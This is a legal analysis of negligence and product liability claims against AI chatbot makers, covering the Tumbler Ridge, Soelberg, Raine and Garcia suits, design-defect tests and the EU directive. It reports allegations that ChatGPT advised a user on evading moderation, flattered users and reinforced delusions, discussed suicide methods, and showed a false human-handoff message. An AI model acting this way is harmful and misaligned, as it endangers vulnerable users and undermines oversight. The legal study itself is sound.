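The Tumbler Ridge cases raise the duty to warn more directly, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the attacker's account months before she killed eight people. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims once 30 new claimants had joined, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's government filed its own suit in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

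The claimants sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The choice of court could affect the outcome. Canadian courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and they have been cautious about imposing duties to control other adults. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court held that the hosts of a private party generally owed no duty to someone injured by a guest who drove home drunk. A commercial service that banned a user for discussing violence differs from a party host, but the claimants would have to explain why that difference creates a duty.

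OpenAI also argues that no law required it to report the attacker. In a motion that became public in less redacted form on December 7, 2026, it denied having the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person. This is a sound reading of *Tarasoff*, so the claimants need either to extend that case or to rely on another source of duty. They can't rely on a reporting statute, since Van Dort found none in the US or Canada that would have applied.

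In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court said that claimants who argue a defendant should have protected them from a third party must first show a special relationship or another recognised source of duty, before a court weighs policy factors such as foreseeability and the burden on the defendant. The claimants therefore can't win on foreseeability alone, even if OpenAI's staff saw the danger.

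OpenAI can also cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which a federal appeals court held that a website owed no duty to a user who bought fatal drugs through another user. The site's recommendations and notifications were neutral tools, and the dangerous messages came from its users. The comparison is weaker for ChatGPT because it writes its own replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) cites reporting by Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised the attacker on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. If the claimants can prove that, they can accuse OpenAI of adding to the danger as well as failing to warn of it.

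OpenAI replies that the claimants have quoted the chats selectively. By its count, ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of the attacker's requests and urged her more than 500 times to get professional help. It also says that her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about newer versions of the model. These figures are good evidence that the filters often worked, but they also raise the question of why a user who triggered so many refusals could keep a second account. When a company's software refuses the same person hundreds of times, the company has an easy way to tell that someone should look at the account.

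On breach, OpenAI's best point is that its reviewers applied the rule then in force and found no credible and imminent planning. As with Wal-Mart's manual, following an internal rule doesn't prove reasonable care. The claimants can argue that the rule was unreasonable and that a better one would have imposed little burden. Mall's complaint alleges that OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases of possible extreme violence in summer 2025 and that leaders chose not to report most of them. Reporting them all would have meant about ten police inquiries, a small burden compared with the risk of a school shooting.

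OpenAI could answer that a rule has to apply to everyone, including the many users whose cases never reached that meeting. Under its later, looser criteria, it made just over 200 referrals in a quarter, which is some indication of the numbers involved. The company can manage that volume, but nobody has published how many of those users were harmless.

Neither the Florida court nor the California court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed these victims a duty. On December 3 the California judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the attacker's quoted chats entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, but that ruling was about secrecy, not about who should win.

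### Whether monitoring creates a duty

Mall argues that OpenAI assumed a duty by monitoring users and choosing which cases to report. If a court accepted this without qualification, a company that never looked at its logs would be safer from liability than one that looked and made a mistake. US internet law faced the same problem in 1995, when a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Congress passed a law the next year to remove the penalty for moderating.

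The usual limits on voluntary duties reduce the problem. If a company's detector misses a planned attack, the victims are no worse off than if the company had never built it, and they probably didn't know it existed. They therefore can't easily show increased risk or reliance. Mall asserts that OpenAI's poor safety work increased the danger, but she will need to explain how. A parent who stopped checking a teenager's phone because OpenAI had promised alerts would have a much better claim.

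The situation is different when someone reports a specific danger and the company responds. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who says she submitted an abuse notice about a user who was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account or take any other action. If she relied on that reply instead of seeking help elsewhere, it may have left her worse off.

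Monitoring can also hurt a company, because a firm that reads a plan for violence and does nothing looks worse to a jury than one that never saw it. But ignorance isn't a complete defence, because negligence also covers what a company should have known. If a court finds that releasing a general chatbot creates a duty to limit foreseeable violence, failing to look for danger could itself be a breach, as failing to carry a radio was in *The T.J. Hooper*.

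Courts would therefore do better to base any duty on the risks of the product than on the decision to monitor it. Both companies would then owe the same duty, and the one that monitored could use its monitoring as evidence of care. If a court based the duty only on monitoring, cautious lawyers would advise companies to monitor less.

### Proposals for defining reasonable care

Some scholars think ordinary negligence is a poor fit for AI. Their proposals differ mainly over whose conduct the court should examine and what it should compare that conduct with.

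In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott proposes judging a machine's action as if a person had done it, once the machine is safer on average than the people it replaces. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would have given the same answer and would not need to examine how the company trained the model. This test is attractive in the FSU case because a librarian who had heard everything Ikner allegedly told ChatGPT would probably not have told him when the building was busiest. But no librarian talks with hundreds of millions of people or remembers months of their conversations. It is also hard to show that a chatbot is safer than the people it replaces when it combines the work of a tutor, a search engine and a friend.

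Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take a different approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI systems have no intentions a court can examine, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, including a duty to reduce risk reasonably. This approach fits existing negligence law well and focuses on decisions a company can change. But it leaves open how much risk reduction is enough, which is the hardest question in the FSU and Tumbler Ridge cases.

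Professional standards offer one way to fill that gap. Courts generally judge doctors by what competent doctors do, so custom counts for more than it did in *The T.J. Hooper*. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi considers extending this approach to AI developers. He concludes that it may eventually suit questions on which experts reasonably disagree, but for now he favours strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. His caution about professional custom makes sense because AI developers have no licensing body and have changed their practices substantially within a year. A customary standard could therefore protect whatever the largest companies were doing.

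Gabriel Weil also favours strict liability for some harms in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues that negligence cases tend to focus on whether the company omitted a particular precaution, and rarely on whether it should have released the system at all. The FSU complaint partly supports this. Most of its 16 safeguards are additions to a product already on the market, but the last is delaying release. The main objection to strict liability is that a company would have to pay even when no sensible safeguard could have prevented the harm. That might discourage useful services, especially free ones whose benefits go mostly to users.

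In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst argues that businesses and professionals who use AI often can't foresee when a system will fail, so a court may find that they acted reasonably and leave the victim without compensation. A small deployer that rents a model is in much the same position. It can't inspect the model's internals or easily predict a rare dangerous reply, but it can test the finished app, read complaints and restrict a user who seems to be in danger. If courts judged the deployer by those tasks and the developer by its model training and central filters, each company's duty would stay close to what it can control.

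## Judging safeguards in a product liability case

In a product liability case, a court mainly examines the product a company sold rather than the company's conduct, which is the focus in negligence. Under strict liability, which claimants usually plead alongside negligence, a careful company can still lose if a defect in its product injured someone. US courts apply strict liability to products but generally not to services or ideas, so a claimant first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

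Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters most to people who never used it. In a negligence claim, the victims of the FSU shooting must show that OpenAI owed them a duty even though another person attacked them. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. If ChatGPT is a product, the victims can therefore avoid much of the argument about duty, though they still have to prove that a defect caused their injuries.

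### Whether a chatbot is a product

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be like the charts. A chatbot can resemble either, because it explains mushrooms as a book does but is also software that stores information about its users and responds to them.

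The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, an order the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on May 21, 2025. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with invented characters on Character.AI. She complained about content, such as sexual conversations and a character's remarks about suicide, and about the app's design. She alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

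The judge accepted that words and ideas are not products. But she cited a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, allegedly because its app distracted him. That court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed. She reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from those defects.

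That reasoning works well for an age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations, but less well for a missing filter, because a claim that the app should have blocked a sentence is very close to a claim about the sentence itself. A claimant can turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about design by describing it as a missing safeguard.

The order also affects developers that supply models to other companies. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model began at Google and depended on Google's computing services, and the judge let her sue Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component is itself defective, or if the maker substantially helped integrate it into a product and the integration made that product defective. OpenAI probably has a more distant relationship with a deployer such as Portola, but it could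 still be liable under the first rule if its model is defective.

*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because it is a trial judge's order issued before either side had presented evidence. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) notes that the judge refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The defendants also settled four similar cases, according to ABC 17 News, and the terms were not immediately available. No jury or appeals court tested the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give claimants false hope.

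As of early December 2026, no US appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. It has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated California cases, according to National Law Review, and has made a similar argument in three FSU suits, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Ayanian also doubts that courts will extend strict liability to language models, because courts have usually treated software as a service. But the main case cited for this is a 1984 tax dispute over programs on punch cards, which has little bearing on who should pay for an injury.

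### The Soelberg case

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's executor sued OpenAI in a California state court. About three weeks later, Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The lawsuits allege that Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

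OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case while the state case went ahead. He refused on April 13, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. A court could find that GPT-4o encouraged violence against others without finding that it encouraged self-harm, or the reverse. The warning claims could differ too, because they depend on which risks OpenAI knew about.

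Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a five-page ruling that addressed only whether the two cases could run at the same time. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective or whether it caused either death. No later ruling on those questions appears to have been reported.

His distinction between the two kinds of harm still matters to anyone running safeguards. If a company tested its chatbot thoroughly for replies about suicide but never tested how it responds to someone who suspects a relative, it might defend itself well against Soelberg's estate but badly against Adams's.

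### The two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Soelberg's estate argues that nobody would expect a chatbot to confirm a user's paranoid delusions about family members. Jurors can judge that claim from everyday experience, but they have no such experience of where a company should set a classifier's threshold. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test is unsuitable for technical questions of that kind.

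Courts use the risk–utility test to decide whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits. The test is close to the Hand formula, but applies to the design instead of the company's conduct. In California, a jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. Once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, California law requires the company to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

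Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer design that the maker should have used. Florida doesn't, because its Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), but a claimant there can still use an alternative design as evidence. The same chatbot could therefore be defective in one state and not in another.

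Claimants often plead both tests. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that GPT-4o was less safe than consumers expect and that OpenAI could have ended conversations about self-harm or escalated them to a crisis service. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists the need for a feasible alternative as one of the main limits on such claims.

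### Four alternative designs

| Safeguard | Feasible by 2025? | Cost to other users | Evidence that it would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop on self-harm talk | Yes | High: cuts off people who want support | Little, and it could do harm |
| Age check | Yes | Moderate: some adults must show a face or an ID | Depends on what minors get afterwards |
| Session limit | Yes | Low for children, higher for adults doing long tasks | Indirect |
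| Less flattering model | Partly | Fairly low, though some users dislike pushback | The best of the four, but it concerns replies, not injuries |

**A hard stop** is easy to build, because a service that can detect talk of suicide can also close the chat. With the hypothetical suicide detector described earlier, about two-thirds of the messages that triggered a stop would be harmless. The rest would come from suicidal people, and the stop would cut them off from a conversation. OpenAI could therefore argue persuasively that this design is more dangerous than its own.

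A narrower stop is a much stronger alternative. The chatbot could refuse to discuss suicide methods or praise preparations for suicide, but keep talking and connect the user to a crisis line. Shamblin's parents also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human took over. If they can prove this, the safer design is to remove the message or make it true, and no other user would lose anything.

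**An age check** would have been feasible in 2023, when Setzer joined Character.AI, but identifying him as 14 would not have excluded him, because the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Garcia's alternative design therefore has to combine the check with a safer version for teenagers or a ban like the one Character.AI later adopted. A jury would also have to allow for errors in age checks, although these matter less for a 14-year-old than for someone just under 18. An age check would not have helped Shamblin or Soelberg, who were adults.

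**A session limit** needs only a timer. Whether it prevents harm depends on how the chatbot fails. Suppose 0.1% of its first 50 replies in a chat are unsafe, and 1% of those after that. A single chat of 200 replies would contain

(50 × 0.001) + (150 × 0.01) = 1.55

unsafe replies on average, while four chats of 50 would contain 0.2 in total. If the failure rate were the same throughout, splitting the chat would make no difference.

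OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, which helps a claimant who proposes a limit on conversation length. But Soelberg's estate also alleges that ChatGPT's memory carried material from earlier chats into later ones and worsened his psychosis. If so, making him start a new chat would not have cleared the earlier material. A claimant should ask OpenAI for the safeguards' failure rates at different points in a chat, with memory on and off.

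For adults, a reminder or a fresh safety instruction after an hour would probably be a better alternative than a forced stop, because a programmer or novelist may have good reason to work with a chatbot all afternoon.

**A less flattering model** fits the Soelberg allegations best. Soelberg's estate will do better to show what OpenAI could have done in spring 2025, when it was already correcting GPT-4o's flattery, than to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. Outside tests found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, two days after the deaths.

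The clinicians' comparison described earlier also favoured GPT-5, but it assessed the models' replies, not injuries, and nobody has shown how many injuries the change prevented. Some users would also have lost something they valued. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many subscribers objected that the company restored their access within days.

This safeguard is also the hardest to separate from expression. OpenAI can argue that a complaint about a flattering reply is a complaint about words. The estate's best answer is that OpenAI rewarded agreement in training, which affected replies on every subject. The *Garcia* order lends this answer some support, because the judge counted the characters' human mannerisms among the design choices.

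### Failure to warn

A product can be well designed and still be defective because its maker didn't warn of a danger. The claimant has to show that the company knew or should have known of the risk, that users wouldn't have recognised it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes alerts users to the need to check facts, but not to the risk that the chatbot will agree with a delusion.

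OpenAI would have difficulty denying that it knew of that risk. In early May 2025, three months before Soelberg's death, it wrote on its blog that sycophantic behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Few ChatGPT users read the blog, so a jury might reasonably expect a similar notice inside the app.

It is harder to tell whether a warning would have changed anything. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the dangers, and the judge found this sufficient at that stage. Her claim is plausible because a parent can act on a warning, but a man who believes that his family is plotting against him may not. Adams, who was not using the chatbot, might never have seen a warning inside it. Warnings are therefore a poor substitute for a safer design when the danger is delusion.

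Under Florida law, a claim also fails if the person didn't read the company's warnings or already knew the risk. A company that wants to rely on its warnings should show them when they matter, such as after two hours of conversation, and record that it did.

### Duties after release

US product liability law developed around goods that don't return to the maker once sold. Courts usually ask whether a product was defective when its maker sold it, and they rarely require makers to improve older products. Under the modern restatement of US tort law, a maker can have a duty to warn after sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify and effectively reach the people exposed, and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

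A chatbot company has little excuse for not warning users once it knows of a serious danger, because it can show every user a message the next morning. Warning people can be harder for a car maker, which may struggle to find the third owner of an old model.

The company can also change the product. Someone who opens ChatGPT today uses the version OpenAI is running today, whatever the service was like when they signed up. The most sensible date for judging the design is therefore the date of the harmful conversation. This helps claimants because the company has to answer for what it learned after launch. But claimants must also establish which model, system prompt and filters were running that day, and those may have changed several times during months of use.

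Frequent updates create plenty of evidence about alternative designs. Under federal rules, a claimant can't use a fix made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that the fix was feasible if the company disputes this. This restriction doesn't cover fixes made before the injury, so if a company introduced a safeguard for one group of users in March and a user without it was hurt in April, a jury can ask why the company hadn't extended it to everyone.

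A small deployer has less control. It can rewrite its own prompt or add a session limit, but the developer may update the underlying model without asking, which could change the app's behaviour overnight. The deployer should rerun its safety tests after each update, or pay for a version that doesn't change if the developer offers one.

### How design claims fared against social media companies

No jury has yet ruled on these questions for chatbots, so the social media trials of 2026 are the nearest guide. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google's YouTube over harm to her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications, which they compared to a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). This helped them get around Section 230,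 a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Snapchat and TikTok settled before trial.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found both remaining companies liable. It awarded $3 million in damages, 70% of it against Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*. The jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence. Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not the platform, but in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

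The verdict supports the general approach more than any particular safeguard. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors had to decide whether the company was negligent in its "design or operation" and whether it failed to warn. They didn't have to decide whether YouTube was a product, which feature was at fault or what a safer design would have been. A chatbot company therefore can't learn from the verdict whether a timer or a better warning would have been enough.

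Meta's settlement with the states is much larger but less informative about product defects. On August 26, 2026, the company agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures, ending claims by 47 states, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026). The states had accused Meta of misleading the public, breaking the federal law on children's data, and designing its services to ensnare young users. They were seeking about $200 billion, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). A company facing that sum may settle even if it thinks its design was lawful.

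New Mexico, which was not part of the settlement, had already won a $375 million penalty at trial. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, required warnings, restricted AI chatbots and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. That limit, which averages three hours a day, shows that a court may order a session limit, but a monthly total would not have interrupted the four-hour conversation that Shamblin's parents describe.

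Chatbot claimants have an advantage over K.G.M. because the company's own model writes the replies, but they also have a harder time separating design from content. A juror can find fault with autoplay without watching a video, but would struggle to judge whether a chatbot is flattering without reading its replies. Juries may still be unsympathetic to companies. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that when the question is whether the maker could have prevented the harm, jurors tend to replace engineering judgement with hindsight. This risk is greatest when the safeguard was cheap and the company has since installed it.

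### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

US courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled that question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the company's servers. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a paid app can be liable for the app.

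The directive doesn't resolve the difficulty in *Garcia*. Its introductory text says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product, so a European court will still have to decide whether a harmful chatbot reply is information or the output of a defective machine. The second reading seems better because the reply results from the company's design choices, but no court has had the chance to confirm it.

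A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Claimants can seek compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, without having to prove carelessness.

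Makers remain responsible after the sale for as long as they control the product, for example by supplying updates. A company can't escape liability by showing that the software was safe at launch if a later update made it dangerous, or if the company failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. This rule suits a chatbot that its maker changes every week better than the traditional US rule does.

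The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
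- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a user in Lyon claims that a companion app encouraged a delusion, and the company defies a court order to hand over its tests of long conversations. The company would then have to prove that the app was safe, probably using the tests it withheld.

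Older products stay under the EU's 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. ChatGPT has been on the European market since 2022, but it could still come under the new directive, whose introductory text treats a product as newly supplied when it is substantially modified. A new model would probably count as a substantial modification, while a small change to the system prompt probably would not. The first cases may therefore involve long arguments about which update brought a product under the new directive.

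Member states had until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. A claimant needs to check whether the relevant country has passed its law, because an EU directive doesn't by itself let people sue a private company. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on fault-based AI claims, so negligence cases will still follow each country's own rules.

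### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring US law closer to the European position. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers could also be liable, mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

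The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, but a jury would still have to decide whether a particular safeguard's benefits justified the burden it placed on other users.

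## Proving or defeating a claim: causation, defences and company records

A claimant who proves that a safeguard was inadequate must still prove that its failure caused the injury, and then overcome the company's defences. Causation and the defences both depend heavily on records, most of which the company holds. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the two sides describe the same conversations in opposite ways.

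### Two accounts of the same chats

Adam Raine died by suicide in California on April 11, 2025, aged 16, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, includes claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. The table's account of OpenAI's position comes from Insurance Journal (2025), Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* and OpenAI's own statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). No court has tested either side's account, so everything in the table is an allegation.

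| | The family's allegations | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation | A general denial; the family quoted the chats selectively |
| Helpline prompts | ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but went on discussing suicide methods | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
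| Model policy | OpenAI dropped a rule requiring refusals in May 2024 and loosened its policy again in February 2025 | A general denial |
| Adam's history | ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family | He had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and said people ignored his cries for help |
| Terms of use | He used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had designed it to work | He broke rules against self-harm queries and getting round safeguards, and under-18s need a parent's consent |

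Neither side's count shows what matters most, whether each of ChatGPT's replies offered help, did harm, or both. The family says ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but every crisis referral would add to that total. The 100 referrals OpenAI counts may have appeared in the same replies as dangerous information. A jury would learn more from a chronological list of every high-risk message and ChatGPT's reply.

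Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 allegedly scored above 50% and only 23 above 90%, so the number of chances OpenAI had to act depends on the threshold. The family presents these as scores that OpenAI's systems recorded during the chats, but the complaint doesn't explain how the family obtained them. If its lawyers ran the messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool afterwards, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what it knew.

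Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family also argues OpenAI could have stopped the conversations because it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. Those blocks show that the company can refuse to answer, but a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognise than suicidal intent, and wrongly refusing lyrics does little harm.

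The complaint reproduces OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, which required ChatGPT to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The family calls this a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text is narrower. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. It instructed ChatGPT to provide crisis resources where applicable, but not to "change or quit the conversation". The February 2025 version removed self-harm from the list of disallowed content but still forbade the model to encourage or enable it.

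The family says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, but his worsening condition could also explain the rise. Moreover, a rulebook has no effect until the company trains or instructs the model to follow it.

### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, which brings similar California lawsuits before one judge. In an order of February 3, 2026, reproduced in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination of 12 cases and paused them all until the court system assigned a judge to manage them. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the executor in the Adams case, opposed it.

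Coordinating the lawsuits prevents conflicting rulings on the same question, but it can delay a family whose case is ready to proceed. The coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date for *Raine* appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

### What would have happened if the safeguard had worked

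In California, a failure causes an injury if it was a substantial factor in the injury. A failure usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway. The jury therefore has to decide what would have happened if the safeguard had worked, and the answer depends on which safeguard the claimant bases the claim on.

Suppose a family argues that the company should have alerted the parents. The alert helps only if the detector flags the account, a reviewer sends the notice and the parents then manage to prevent the death. If the chances of those steps are 95%, 80% and 60%, the chance that the alert would have saved the user is

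0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.46.

Each step was likely to succeed, but the family would still lose, because it has to show that the alert would more likely than not have made the difference.

A safeguard can be worth having even if no individual family can win a case over its absence. Under the Hand formula, a reasonable company might have to install a cheap safeguard that prevents one death in 20. But each of the 20 families could show only a 5% chance that it would have saved their relative. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a medical case, a California appeals court refused to award damages for the loss of a chance of survival of 50% or less.

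Repeated warning signs improve a claimant's odds of proving causation. The Raines allege that Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4, 2025. If three alerts to a parent would each have had a 30% chance of preventing his death, the chance that at least one would have worked is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That assumes the alerts were independent, but a parent who misunderstood the first might also misunderstand the others.

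The family's best evidence on causation is an exchange in which Adam allegedly wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. It is evidence, in Adam's own words, of what he might otherwise have done. OpenAI can answer that he also said people had ignored earlier cries for help, so people might not have noticed this sign either. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, because a defendant can be liable for making a vulnerable person's condition worse.

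Test data can provide some of the evidence on causation. For each dangerous reply, OpenAI could rerun the conversation up to that point 1,000 times with the proposed safeguard on, and count how many of the new replies are safe. It would need the exact model, system prompt, memory and filter settings from the day of the original conversation.

The tests also have to resemble the conversation at issue. The Raines cite OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The lower figure dates from August 2025, so it is better evidence of how the model behaved that April than of what OpenAI knew at the time.

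Rerunning Adam's chat with the safeguard on shows how ChatGPT would have replied, but it can't establish what he would have done. The closest evidence of how a safeguard affects people may come from a gradual launch, in which some users get it weeks before others. The company could compare how many people in each group contacted a crisis line or came back to talk about suicide. It probably couldn't compare deaths, because they are rare and it seldom hears about them.

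The question is harder when no single reply seems dangerous. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, says that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character would suffer. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib counted 32 uses of the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, in three sessions. A filter for suicide methods might have found nothing to block in such a discussion. To help, a safeguard would have had to detect a change in the user over time, and it would also have wrongly flagged many philosophy students.

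### When a suicide or a crime breaks the chain

Another person's choice can break the legal chain between a company's failure and the harm, even if the harm wouldn't have happened without that failure. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such a choice. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a merely careless defendant could be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. Evidence that Adam planned his death for weeks would help OpenAI under that test.

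The Raines can reply that suicide was what OpenAI's safeguards were meant to prevent, so it can't count as an unexpected interruption. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for hospitals that treat suicidal patients. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. The Raines therefore have a better case if they focus on the information and encouragement ChatGPT gave rather than the help it failed to arrange. Words alone can be enough, as in 2019, when the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

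A crime also tends to break the chain of causation unless the risk of that kind of crime is what made the company's conduct careless. OpenAI can cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver using the video-calling app FaceTime crashed into a family's car. The parents argued that Apple should have used a lock-out for drivers that it had already patented. A California appeals court held that Apple owed them no duty and that its design was not the legal cause of the crash. Claimants can reply that FaceTime did not advise the driver, whereas ChatGPT allegedly answered a gunman's questions.

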